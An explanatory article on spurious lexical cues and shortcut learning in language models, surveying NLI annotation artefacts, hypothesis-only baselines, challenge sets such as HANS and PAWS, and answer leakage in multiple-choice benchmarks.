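# Spurious lexical associations in language models, and the critique of over-parameterised pre-trained models

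## What is a spurious lexical association?

A spurious lexical association is a link between a word or phrase and an answer that holds in a language model's training data but isn't part of what makes the answer right. A model that relies on such a link does well until the word appears with a different answer. Researchers have found these links in many of the datasets they use to test whether models understand text. The findings contribute to a broader criticism that large pre-trained models may owe their high scores more to surface statistics than to meaning.

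### One item, two ways to get it right

Some of the clearest cases come from natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a widely used collection of such pairs, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). One pair has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". All five people who judged the pair labelled it a contradiction.

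A human reader labels the item above a contradiction by comparing the two sentences, since a man cannot inspect a uniform in his sleep. A model could reach the same label from the hypothesis alone, because of how the SNLI hypotheses were written. About 2,500 crowd workers were shown photo captions and, for each one, wrote a sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Many captions describe people doing things, and an easy way to write a false sentence about them is to say that they are sleeping. As Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) note in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, "sleeping" contradicts any activity. "Nobody" works the same way for any caption with people in it. A hypothesis that contains either word is therefore probably a contradiction whatever the premise, and a model that has learned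 only this will label the item correctly.

In this example, the word "sleeping" is the cue, the surface feature associated with the label. The relation between the two sentences is the core feature, which determines the right answer. If the premise is "A man is napping on a park bench" instead, the same hypothesis becomes an entailment, but a model that relies on the cue will still answer "contradiction".

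Some correct answers given without the premise, though, come from what people already know about the world rather than from a fluke of the data. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) argues that interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, but makes some allowance for background knowledge. Anyone can tell that "The campaign was sentient" is false without reading a premise, because campaigns are not sentient.

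### Association as a share

Poliak and colleagues measured the link with a conditional probability. Take all the occurrences of a word *w* in the hypotheses, and work out what share of them falls under the label *l*:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

A word is associated with a label when p(l | w) is clearly higher than p(l), the share of all items that carry the label. In SNLI, p(l) is about a third for each label, because every worker had to write one sentence of each kind.

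Here is a small invented dataset of 900 items, in which "nobody" occurs at most once per hypothesis:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains "nobody" | 1 | 3 | 36 | 40 |
| does not contain it | 299 | 297 | 264 | 860 |
| all items | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |

Of the 40 "nobody" items, 36 (0.90) are contradictions, compared with 300 of 900 (0.33) in the whole set. A hypothesis containing "nobody" is 2.7 times as likely to be a contradiction as one picked at random. Gururangan and colleagues use the logarithm of this ratio, called pointwise mutual information. The 0.90 share is invented, but it is close to those Poliak and colleagues found in SNLI, which were 0.88 for "sleeping" and 1.00 for "Nobody". The four "nobody" items that are not contradictions are the counterexamples, in which the cue suggests the wrong answer.

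A single word improves a model's accuracy only slightly. A rule that answers "contradiction" when an item contains "nobody" and "entailment" otherwise gets 36 + 299 = 335 items right, or 37%, compared with 33% for a constant answer. The gain is small because "nobody" is rare. A model gains more when it uses many such words, some for each label.

Counts matter as well as shares. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has a perfect share of 1.00, but one word in 27 would manage that by luck, and a large vocabulary holds plenty of rare words. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, therefore use a test that takes both into account:

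z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected if the word carried no information (a third, with three balanced labels), and n the number of times the word occurs. For "nobody" in the invented data, z is 7.6, far more than chance would produce. But a common word that occurs 5,000 times with a share of only 0.37 reaches 5.5, so even a very slight skew can be more than chance would produce. Researchers disagree about whether every such skew should be called "spurious"; Gardner and colleagues hold that it should in tasks meant to test language understanding.

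Besides a single word, a cue can be a sentence pattern or lexical overlap, the share of words in one text that also occur in the other. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) study sequences of parts of speech, and call a sequence spuriously predictive in a subject area when it is significantly more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole. They use the probability of a pattern given a subject area, whereas Poliak uses the probability of a label given a word, but the two comparisons are equivalent by Bayes' rule, since p(pattern | subject)/p(pattern) equals p(subject | pattern)/p(subject). In their leading example, a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but makes no sense. The model may simply have memorised that Paris goes with France, so they also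 check whether accuracy falls when a question uses the sentence pattern of another subject area.

### The models and their training

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each word that could come next or fill a gap. A chat model writes its replies by using these probabilities to choose one word at a time.

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training changes in small steps, so that its outputs fit the training material better. The OLMo-2 models that Shaib and colleagues used have between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters.

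Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts missing or following words in unlabelled text. For OLMo-2, this text contained 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Fine-tuning starts from a model's pre-trained parameters and adjusts them to suit one task by training on labelled examples, such as the 550,152 training pairs in SNLI.

Post-training turns a pre-trained model into a chat model. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable replies, on people's preferences between replies, and on rewards for good results.

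A model is over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training item without error. As a rough gauge, the smallest OLMo-2 model has about 1,800 parameters for each SNLI training pair. In such a model, many different parameter settings fit the training data equally well. Some use the core feature, some use cues, and some memorise the items.

### Why an ordinary test misses the cue

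The usual check on a trained model is its in-distribution accuracy, or its accuracy on held-out items collected in the same way as the training data. This check can detect memorisation. For example, Bowman and colleagues built a simple classifier, largely from individual words and word pairs, that correctly labelled 99.7% of the SNLI training pairs but only 78.2% of the test pairs. The check cannot detect a model's reliance on a cue that the test items share with the training items.

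*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account that covers images and game-playing programs as well as text. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In one example, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position instead of appearance.

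At least three rules fit those training pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same results on a test set with the same arrangement. The network also had no way to determine from the training pictures which rule its makers intended, because nothing in the data indicates that people would go by shape.

The invented NLI dataset shows how little a spurious association can lower a test score. A model might do real inference on every item except those containing "nobody", which it always labels "contradiction". On a test set with the same counts, it would get only the four counterexamples wrong out of 900 items, lowering its accuracy by 0.4 of a percentage point, which is easy to overlook. If a word's observed share is 1.00, as with "Nobody" in SNLI, a test set with the same share has no counterexamples, so the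 association would not lower accuracy at all.

Collecting more items in the same way does not help either. Gardner and colleagues show why with a simplified model of how people write data for a task with two balanced labels. A writer thinks of items at random, but if an item pairs a certain word with the less expected label, the writer discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. Among the items that contain the word, the share with the expected label is then 1/(2 − r). This is 0.5 for an unbiased writer and 0.83 for one who discards four out of five items with the less expected pairing. The share does not depend on the number of items, so a bigger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the same skew.

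Exposing the cue requires test items in which it no longer predicts the answer, as with the rearranged stars and moons. For text, researchers build challenge sets, in which a known cue points to the wrong answer in many or all of the items. Someone has to suspect the cue before they can build such a set.

### Where the association comes from

In the examples so far, the cue is in a **labelled task dataset**, and the model has learned it by training on that dataset. A cue that results from how the data was collected is called a dataset artefact (Gururangan and colleagues call it an annotation artifact). They point out that an artefact does not make any single item wrong, and "The man is sleeping" does contradict its premise. The problem is the mix of items, which anyone with the dataset can look for by counting words. A language model can also pick up associations in three other places, and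 evidence about one does not automatically apply to another.

The **pre-training text** is the largest of these. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports an experiment in which Llama-70B classified patients' drug use from their notes without having seen any examples of the task. It wrongly inferred drug use 66% of the time when the notes recorded drinking, against 29% when they did not; for smoking the figures were 61% and 30%. The model cannot have learned this from a task dataset. The study suggests pre-training as the source, which is likely, though the comparison does not rule out later training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) proposes a mechanism in a causal diagram, which is an argument rather than a measurement. In the diagram, pre-training links the events mentioned in a text to particular answers, and these links then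 affect predictions in every later task.

Post-training data can teach a model to associate cues with whole behaviours as well as with labels. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, describe how developers assemble this data from separate collections, each meant to teach one thing, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. If the prompts in the coding collection happen to use formal vocabulary, the model may learn to respond to formal vocabulary with code. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's chat model Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues attribute the reply to some feature of the prompt that triggers a habit of contradicting the user. They also note that, unlike NLI items, which have a right label, post-training examples demonstrate a behaviour and seldom show where it should stop.

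Finally, the association can come from the **examples in a prompt**. A user can show a model a few solved cases and then a new one, and the model will often follow the same pattern. This is called in-context learning. It does not change the model's parameters, so the association lasts only as long as the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, added a neutral word such as "movie" to the example texts with one label and to the test texts with the other. The accuracy of GPT2-large, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 63% to 22% on a set of film reviews. Random guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy changed little when they added the word only to the examples or only to the test texts, so the word did not simply make the reviews harder to classify.

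The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) mainly distinguishes shortcuts a model learns in training from shortcuts it picks up from the examples in its prompt. It adds that the former can make the latter easier to acquire, so a given wrong answer may well come from both.

### What is in dispute

Few researchers doubt that the associations exist in the data. The arguments are about the models.

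A skewed count in a dataset does not show that models rely on the cue, because a model trained on that dataset might still use the core feature to answer. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, review studies in which scores fell steeply once such cues were removed, and conclude that higher benchmark scores do not necessarily mean better understanding. Geirhos and colleagues likewise warn against assuming that a model that succeeds on a dataset has the ability the dataset is meant to test, but they say explicitly that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities.

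Studies disagree on whether larger models rely less on spurious cues. A larger model trained on more text has more data from which to learn the core feature, but also more capacity to pick up cues. Song and colleagues cite numerous studies in which scaling up did not help, and several in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts. Tang and colleagues also found larger models more prone to shortcuts in their prompt experiments, though their models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. In contrast, Bihani and Rayz mention earlier research that credited large pre-trained models with robustness on unfamiliar data.

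Shaib and colleagues ask whether language models use knowledge of meaning and subject matter or only exploit shallow patterns of syntax. A model can do both. Murray and colleagues say Haiku 4.5 "clearly knows" the sum it rejected, because its reply goes on to state the sum correctly. Whether a cue can override such knowledge is a separate question from how much of it, and what sort, a model gains from unlabelled text.

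## How do datasets give away their answers in single words?

Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, and were asked to write one sentence for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", Bowman and colleagues' instructions for SNLI gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a definitely true sentence, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false.

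The example in effect gave workers a method for each label. They could write a sentence that must be true by making the caption vaguer, and one that might be true by adding something the caption leaves open, such as a purpose. For a false sentence, they could have the same characters do something incompatible with the caption, or deny that anyone is there. As Poliak and colleagues point out, the procedure neither guided workers towards less obvious sentences nor rewarded them for writing any.

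### The words each recipe leaves behind

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in both datasets by how strongly they are associated with each label, and the results reflect the annotators' strategies. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to use generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which probably replace a dog, a guitar and a beach in the caption. They also replace exact numbers with approximations like "some" and "at least". Neutral hypotheses tend to have modifiers ("tall", "sad"), superlatives ("first", "favorite") and clauses that give a cause or purpose, often marked by "because". Contradictions tend to contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They also mention cats surprisingly often, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

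Some two-word phrases predict the label even more reliably. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" is labelled "contradiction". This is probably because negating the premise is an easy way to write a contradiction, as when "A boy in a large pool" becomes "Nobody is in a pool".

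The length of a hypothesis also hints at its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Adding a detail to make a hypothesis neutral also makes it longer, and some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

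They suspect that the dog example itself primed the workers, since "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause all appear in it. That probably explains some of the vocabulary, but it can't explain all of it, because similar habits turn up in MultiNLI. To get away from photo captions, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten kinds of English, including government reports, telephone calls, travel guides and fiction, and showed workers different examples for different kinds. The 387 workers still had to write one sentence for each label. "Outdoors" dropped off the list of top entailment words, but "some", "something" and "various" took its place. "Because" still pointed to neutral and "nothing" to contradiction.

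### Labelling without the premise

Even the most predictive of these words are fairly rare, so it matters how well they predict the answer together. To measure this, Gururangan and colleagues trained a partial-input baseline, a classifier that received no premises. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a bag of words and adjacent word pairs and otherwise ignores word order.

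The classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, while always giving the most common label would score 34.3%. The best full model tested, which read both sentences, scored 86.5%. The classifier therefore closed more than 60% of the gap between that baseline and the best model without doing any inference.

MultiNLI has two test sets. The "matched" set draws on the same five kinds of text as the training data, and the "mismatched" set draws on the other five. The classifier scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. More varied premises seem to have reduced the problem but not removed it. The clues the classifier learned worked almost as well on kinds of text it hadn't been trained on, as one would expect if they came from the writing task and not from the subject matter.

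### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then used the classifier to split each test set into Easy items, which it got right without the premise, and Hard items, which it got wrong. They trained three of the stronger NLI models of the time (DAM, ESIM and DIIN, all neural networks that compare the two sentences) and scored them on each part. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

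| Model | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | Matched Easy | Matched Hard | Mismatched Easy | Mismatched Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 | 85.2 | 58.9 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 | 86.8 | 64.4 |

Every model did at least 20 points worse on the Hard items. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on the artefacts and were worse at inference than the field had thought.

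The second conclusion is safer than the first. A model that used only the fastText classifier's clues would score zero on the Hard items, because the classifier got every one of them wrong. These models scored between 56% and 73%, so they must have used some information from the premise. Reliance on clues may not explain the whole gap, either. "The man is sleeping" contains a clue, but it also blatantly contradicts a caption about a man running, so a model that compared the two sentences would find it easy too. Some of the Hard items may be difficult even for a model that makes that comparison.

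Deleting the Easy items and keeping the rest can create new artefacts. In the invented dataset of the previous section, 36 of the 40 hypotheses with "nobody" were contradictions. Deleting those 36 leaves four that are all entailed or neutral, so "nobody" now rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues add that Easy items contain real inferences a model ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal. They would prefer to balance the clues across the labels.

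### Written, judged or converted

If hypotheses give away their labels because people wrote them to fit those labels, datasets made in other ways should have less of this problem. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only model on each of ten NLI datasets, which they grouped by how the hypotheses were produced. In two of them, SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote a hypothesis for a given label. In five, the makers generated or paired the sentences mostly automatically, and people only judged the label. The other three are "recast", meaning that a program converted data from another language task into premises and hypotheses. The gains below are in percentage points over always answering with the most common label.

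| Origin of the hypotheses | Datasets that beat the baseline | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a label | 2 of 2 | SNLI 35, MultiNLI 20 |
| Judged | 2 of 5 | SciTail 7, JOCI 5 |
| Recast | 2 of 3 | SPR 21, FN+ 4 |

Six of the ten datasets leaked clues to their answers. SNLI leaked by far the most, but the model gained about as much over the baseline on SPR, which a program converted from other data, as it did on MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by construction method, and differences in dataset size make one hard to establish. The model beat the baseline on all six datasets with 25,000 or more items, but not on the four with about 10,000 or fewer. Some of those four may have been too small for the model to learn any clues they contain.

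Size is probably only part of the explanation. In MPE, one of the four, the words most skewed towards a label are much less skewed than in SNLI. Of the MPE hypotheses with "sitting", 51% are contradictions, compared with 88% of the SNLI hypotheses with "sleeping". In another, DPR, nearly all the words occur equally often under both labels because of how the dataset is designed. Each item starts from a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the program makes one hypothesis that replaces the pronoun with the right noun and one that replaces it with the wrong noun.

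The recast datasets that did leak show that clues can get in even when no one writes the sentences by hand. To make FN+, a program replaced a word with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of the model's answers that Poliak and colleagues read, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. The model was apparently using bad grammar as a clue that a hypothesis was not entailed. SPR is a less damning case because a model can often use background knowledge to label hypotheses such as "The campaign was sentient" correctly.

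### Story endings

The same weakness had already appeared in a different task. The ROC story cloze task was meant to test common sense. A system reads the first four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings, one coherent and one not, both written by the same worker. The task's makers had taken care to test it with nine baselines, all of which scored close to chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a simple linear classifier to pick the right ending to a story using only the endings. Its inputs were each ending's length, its word sequences (with nouns, verbs and other content words replaced by their parts of speech) and its four-character sequences. The classifier was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and scored only 2.3 points below the best published system.

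The differences it used are small. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings had more adjectives and more uses of "and", while wrong ones more often opened with a name and used negative words such as "hates". Since the same person wrote both endings, differences between authors can't explain these patterns. Schwartz and colleagues attribute them to people writing differently when they have to make something incoherent.

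The style classifier did worse on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two statements is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. It scored 53.2%, close to guessing. COPA's makers had told their writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and Schwartz and colleagues take the result as a sign that simple instructions may help. They also note that COPA has only 1,000 items, which may partly explain the low score.

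### Language models as writers

Dataset builders now often use language models in place of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested how this affects the artefacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b a third of the SNLI training captions and almost the same instructions that the SNLI workers had received, which produced three new versions of the dataset. They then fine-tuned BERT, a small pre-trained model from 2018, to label hypotheses without the premise. This table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent, with the source of the test data across the top.

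| Trained on | SNLI | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (people) | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

Labels were easier to recover from the hypotheses written by all three language models than from those written by crowd workers. GPT-4's hypotheses were the worst, with 96% of the labels recoverable. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's, so bad labels are not the reason. GPT-4 followed the instructions well, but its hypotheses were very repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions.

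The clues also carry over between language models. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses scored between 68% and 81% on another's, about twice what guessing would give. The oddest result is in the top row of the table, where a classifier trained only on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on fresh human ones. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same patterns as the crowd workers, but more consistently. It probably wasn't reciting SNLI from memory, because its hypotheses shared few words with the human ones for the same captions.

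*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a longer version of the study, tested a classifier restricted to the ten most informative words. The classifier scored above 60% on each of the machine-written sets, but on SNLI it barely beat always giving the same answer. Crowd workers had many different habits, while each language model repeated a few patterns thousands of times. Some of the give-away words came from the example in the prompt. The sample neutral sentence contained "someone", which occurs about 4,000 times in Llama-2's data, almost always in neutral hypotheses.

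These generators date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left the output unfiltered, which careful dataset builders would not do. Newer models with more varied prompts might do better, but finished benchmarks show similar problems.

### Benchmarks still in use

Many current benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the partial-input test for these is to hide the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone. On MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions with four options each, it got 39%, where guessing gets 25%. On MMLU-Pro, whose makers had GPT-4 Turbo write extra wrong options to bring the number up to ten, it got 41%, where guessing gets 10%. On a third version, in which a language model wrote both the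 questions and the options, it got 61%. Chandak and colleagues tentatively infer that machine-written options make the problem worse. They are right to be cautious, since the versions also differ in other ways, but the pattern fits what happened with NLI.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used a much cruder probe that shows more clearly which features give away the answers. It reduces each answer to six numbers, which mostly measure length, hedging and negation, and contain no information about meaning. The probe was tested on the current version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common falsehoods and gives each question one true and one false answer. Using only the six numbers, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, against 50% for guessing. Without the count of negation words, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

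Some of this may not count as an artefact, because TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, and a truthful reply to a misconception often contains "no" or "not". Namjoo and colleagues accept this but argue that in a general test of truthfulness, single words should not reveal so much about the answer.

HaluEval QA pairs accurate answers with false ones written by a language model. The false answers average 11.2 words, while the accurate ones average 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues compare benchmarks by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance). HaluEval QA has an AUC of 0.973, the highest of the 14 benchmarks they audited. TruthfulQA has 0.715, while two older datasets, BoolQ and PIQA, are close to chance at 0.525 and 0.509.

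The two NLI datasets are still above chance, but here MultiNLI (0.641) leaks more than SNLI (0.591), the reverse of their order with the word-based classifiers. A probe detects only the kind of clue it is designed to detect, so a low score does not show that a dataset is free of clues. Similarly, hypothesis-only tests miss clues that require seeing both sentences, such as the word overlap when an entailed hypothesis uses only words from its premise.

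### A clue in the data and a clue in use

A high score shows that a classifier trained to find clues can find them, but a language model answering the full question may not need them, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. In their tests, Qwen3-4B scored 41% on the MMLU-Pro options after training on options alone, but 23% when they simply asked it to choose.

Two other studies give reasons for caution in treating success without the question as evidence that a model relies on shortcuts. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that training a model to reason before it answers raised its accuracy more on complete questions than on options alone. If the model had mainly learned to find clues in the options, one would expect similar gains on both. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses three strong language models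 to answer each item without the question and examines how they do it. Models did much better on items that could be answered from the options alone. However, their accuracy was if anything slightly lower on the items where that success came from a shortcut than on other items. Items that a model can answer without the question may just be easy, and counting them does not show how a model reaches its answers. Finding that out requires tests of the model itself, such as challenge sets.

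## How can one tell that a model relies on the cue?

An ordinary test score can't show whether a model used the cue or the core feature, so researchers change the test items. They write new items where following the cue gives the wrong answer, balance the cue so it carries no information, add or edit a few words, or destroy the part of the input needed to answer properly. If a model fails after such a change, or succeeds when it shouldn't, reliance on the cue is one explanation, though how good an explanation depends on the test.

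### Items on which the cue is wrong

A challenge set is most informative when a model that follows the cue would get every item wrong. If each item has two possible answers, a model that guesses because the sentences are unfamiliar scores about 50%, while one that follows the cue scores close to zero.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built such a set for NLI, called HANS. They suspected that models relied on lexical overlap. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but a model could get this right from overlap alone, because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. If "judge" and "actor" are swapped in the premise, it still contains all those words but no longer entails the hypothesis.

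HANS tests this rule and two narrower versions of it. The last two columns of the table give BERT's accuracy, in per cent, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI.

| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | A pair on which it fails | Entailed items | Non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95 | 16 |
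| Subsequence | any unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98 | 16 |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test items but averaged about 55% over the six parts of HANS. Its scores on the separate parts show that it answered "entailment" almost every time, which the average alone would not distinguish from guessing. Three older models did so even more consistently, scoring between 1% and 11% on the non-entailed parts.

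Training on MultiNLI does little to stop a model from relying on lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could learn a separate rule for negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

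They also checked whether the sentences were too hard. On a sample of HANS, three linguists averaged 97% and online participants averaged 76%, well below the 92% other researchers measured on MultiNLI. But the online participants did about equally well on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%). People find some of these sentences difficult without leaning towards "entailment", so difficulty alone doesn't explain BERT's one-sided errors.

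BERT seems to have the grammar it would need to do without the cue. Earlier work found that the same version of BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires some way of telling subjects from objects. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, it still scored 0% on pairs like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues infer that the information was probably in the model, but that the MultiNLI examples were not enough for it to learn how that information bears on inference.

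One weakness of HANS is that its items come from templates. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten per heuristic, five on which the heuristic works and five on which it fails, and generated 1,000 items from each. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a model can't rely on plausibility, and verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant constructions. But the 15,000 non-entailed items are still more like 15 separate tests, and BERT's accuracy across those tests ranges from 0% to about 50%. Different templates could have produced quite different averages in the table.

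Templates also make the test easy to train for. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar items to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. They then left some templates out of the added data to see whether BERT had learned anything more general, and sometimes it had. But when the added data contained only non-entailed items with passive premises, BERT's accuracy on entailed ones fell from 100% to 0%. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, that a passive premise entails nothing. On an outside set of sentences comparing two things ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), training on all the added items raised accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. A low score on HANS before such training is therefore much stronger evidence that a model relies on the cue than a high score afterwards is that it does not.

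BERT's low score on HANS also doesn't show that the overlap rule accounts for most of its 84% on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues suggest that high scores on NLI test sets may be due to invalid heuristics, but only 0.6% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs fit or contradict this rule. Even if BERT used the rule whenever it applied, most of its 84% must come from something else. A looser tendency to favour entailment when two sentences share many words could affect more items, but HANS doesn't measure that, because its sentence pairs always overlap completely.

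*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) applies the same idea to paraphrase, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. It builds its examples by swapping words in real questions and Wikipedia sentences, so it relies less on templates. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" share every word but aren't paraphrases. Models trained on the paraphrase datasets of the time scored below 40% on PAWS. Larger models have since done better on both HANS and PAWS.

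### Balancing the cue

For some datasets, researchers can balance a cue exactly, so that a model using only that cue must score 50%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this with a test of argument comprehension. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate "warrants", or unstated assumptions, one of which makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, in which case the reason would support the opposite claim.

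*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) presented its dataset as a test of real comprehension. It reported that a simple language model did no better than chance on the test items, and concluded that the task couldn't be solved just by looking at the words. In a later competition, all but one of the systems scored 60% or less. BERT then reached 77% in the best of Niven and Kao's 20 training runs, three points below the average for people without training. Its median was 71%, and its mean was 67% because five of the runs failed to learn anything. The 77% score was surprising because BERT had only 1,210 training items, and many of the arguments depend on knowledge of the world that the items don't supply.

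Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a cue. It occurs in only one of the two warrants in 64% of the items, and in those items the warrant with "not" is right 61% of the time. In the test set the figure is only 52%, so a rule that chose the warrant with "not" where possible and guessed otherwise would score about 52% overall, far below BERT's score. BERT must have used other things as well. Niven and Kao list further cues, including "is", "do", "are" and the phrase "will not", and found that BERT depended less on "not" than simpler models did.

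Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, to see how well it could do with such cues. Its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason brought the best run to 75%, and adding the claim instead brought it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71%, get exactly 77%, which is BERT's full score, and conclude that cues account for all of it. This sum is not very convincing, because it combines the best of 20 runs from each of several experiments, and the medians don't show the same gains. The median was 68% with warrants alone but 57% when BERT also saw the reason.

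Their other test is much better. For each item, they made a copy with the claim negated, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. In the example, the new claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. The reason and the warrants are the same in both versions, so a model that chooses without using the claim makes the same choice twice and is right exactly once. To score above 50%, a model has to take the claim into account, so cues in the warrants alone are not enough, even cues that nobody has thought of.

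BERT, trained on the original items, had a median score of 50% on the balanced test set and 53% in its best run. Niven and Kao conclude that it "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is close to right as a description of the trained model's behaviour on this task, but it does not show that BERT was incapable of learning the task, or even that it had no relevant knowledge. A model that could follow an argument but always gave priority to the wording of the warrants would also score 50%.

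Balancing the warrants doesn't remove every cue, either. When Niven and Kao also balanced the training data, BERT still scored above chance, which they attribute to patterns that link words in the claim to words in the warrants. A partial-input baseline would miss such patterns. Suppose that in an invented NLI dataset, half the premises contain "old" and, independently, half the hypotheses contain "new", and that the answer is "entailment" exactly when both words are present or both are absent. A hypothesis is then entailed half the time whether or not it contains "new", and the same goes for premises and "old". A model given only one of the sentences therefore can't beat guessing, even though a model given both can score 100% by checking for the two words, without understanding either sentence.

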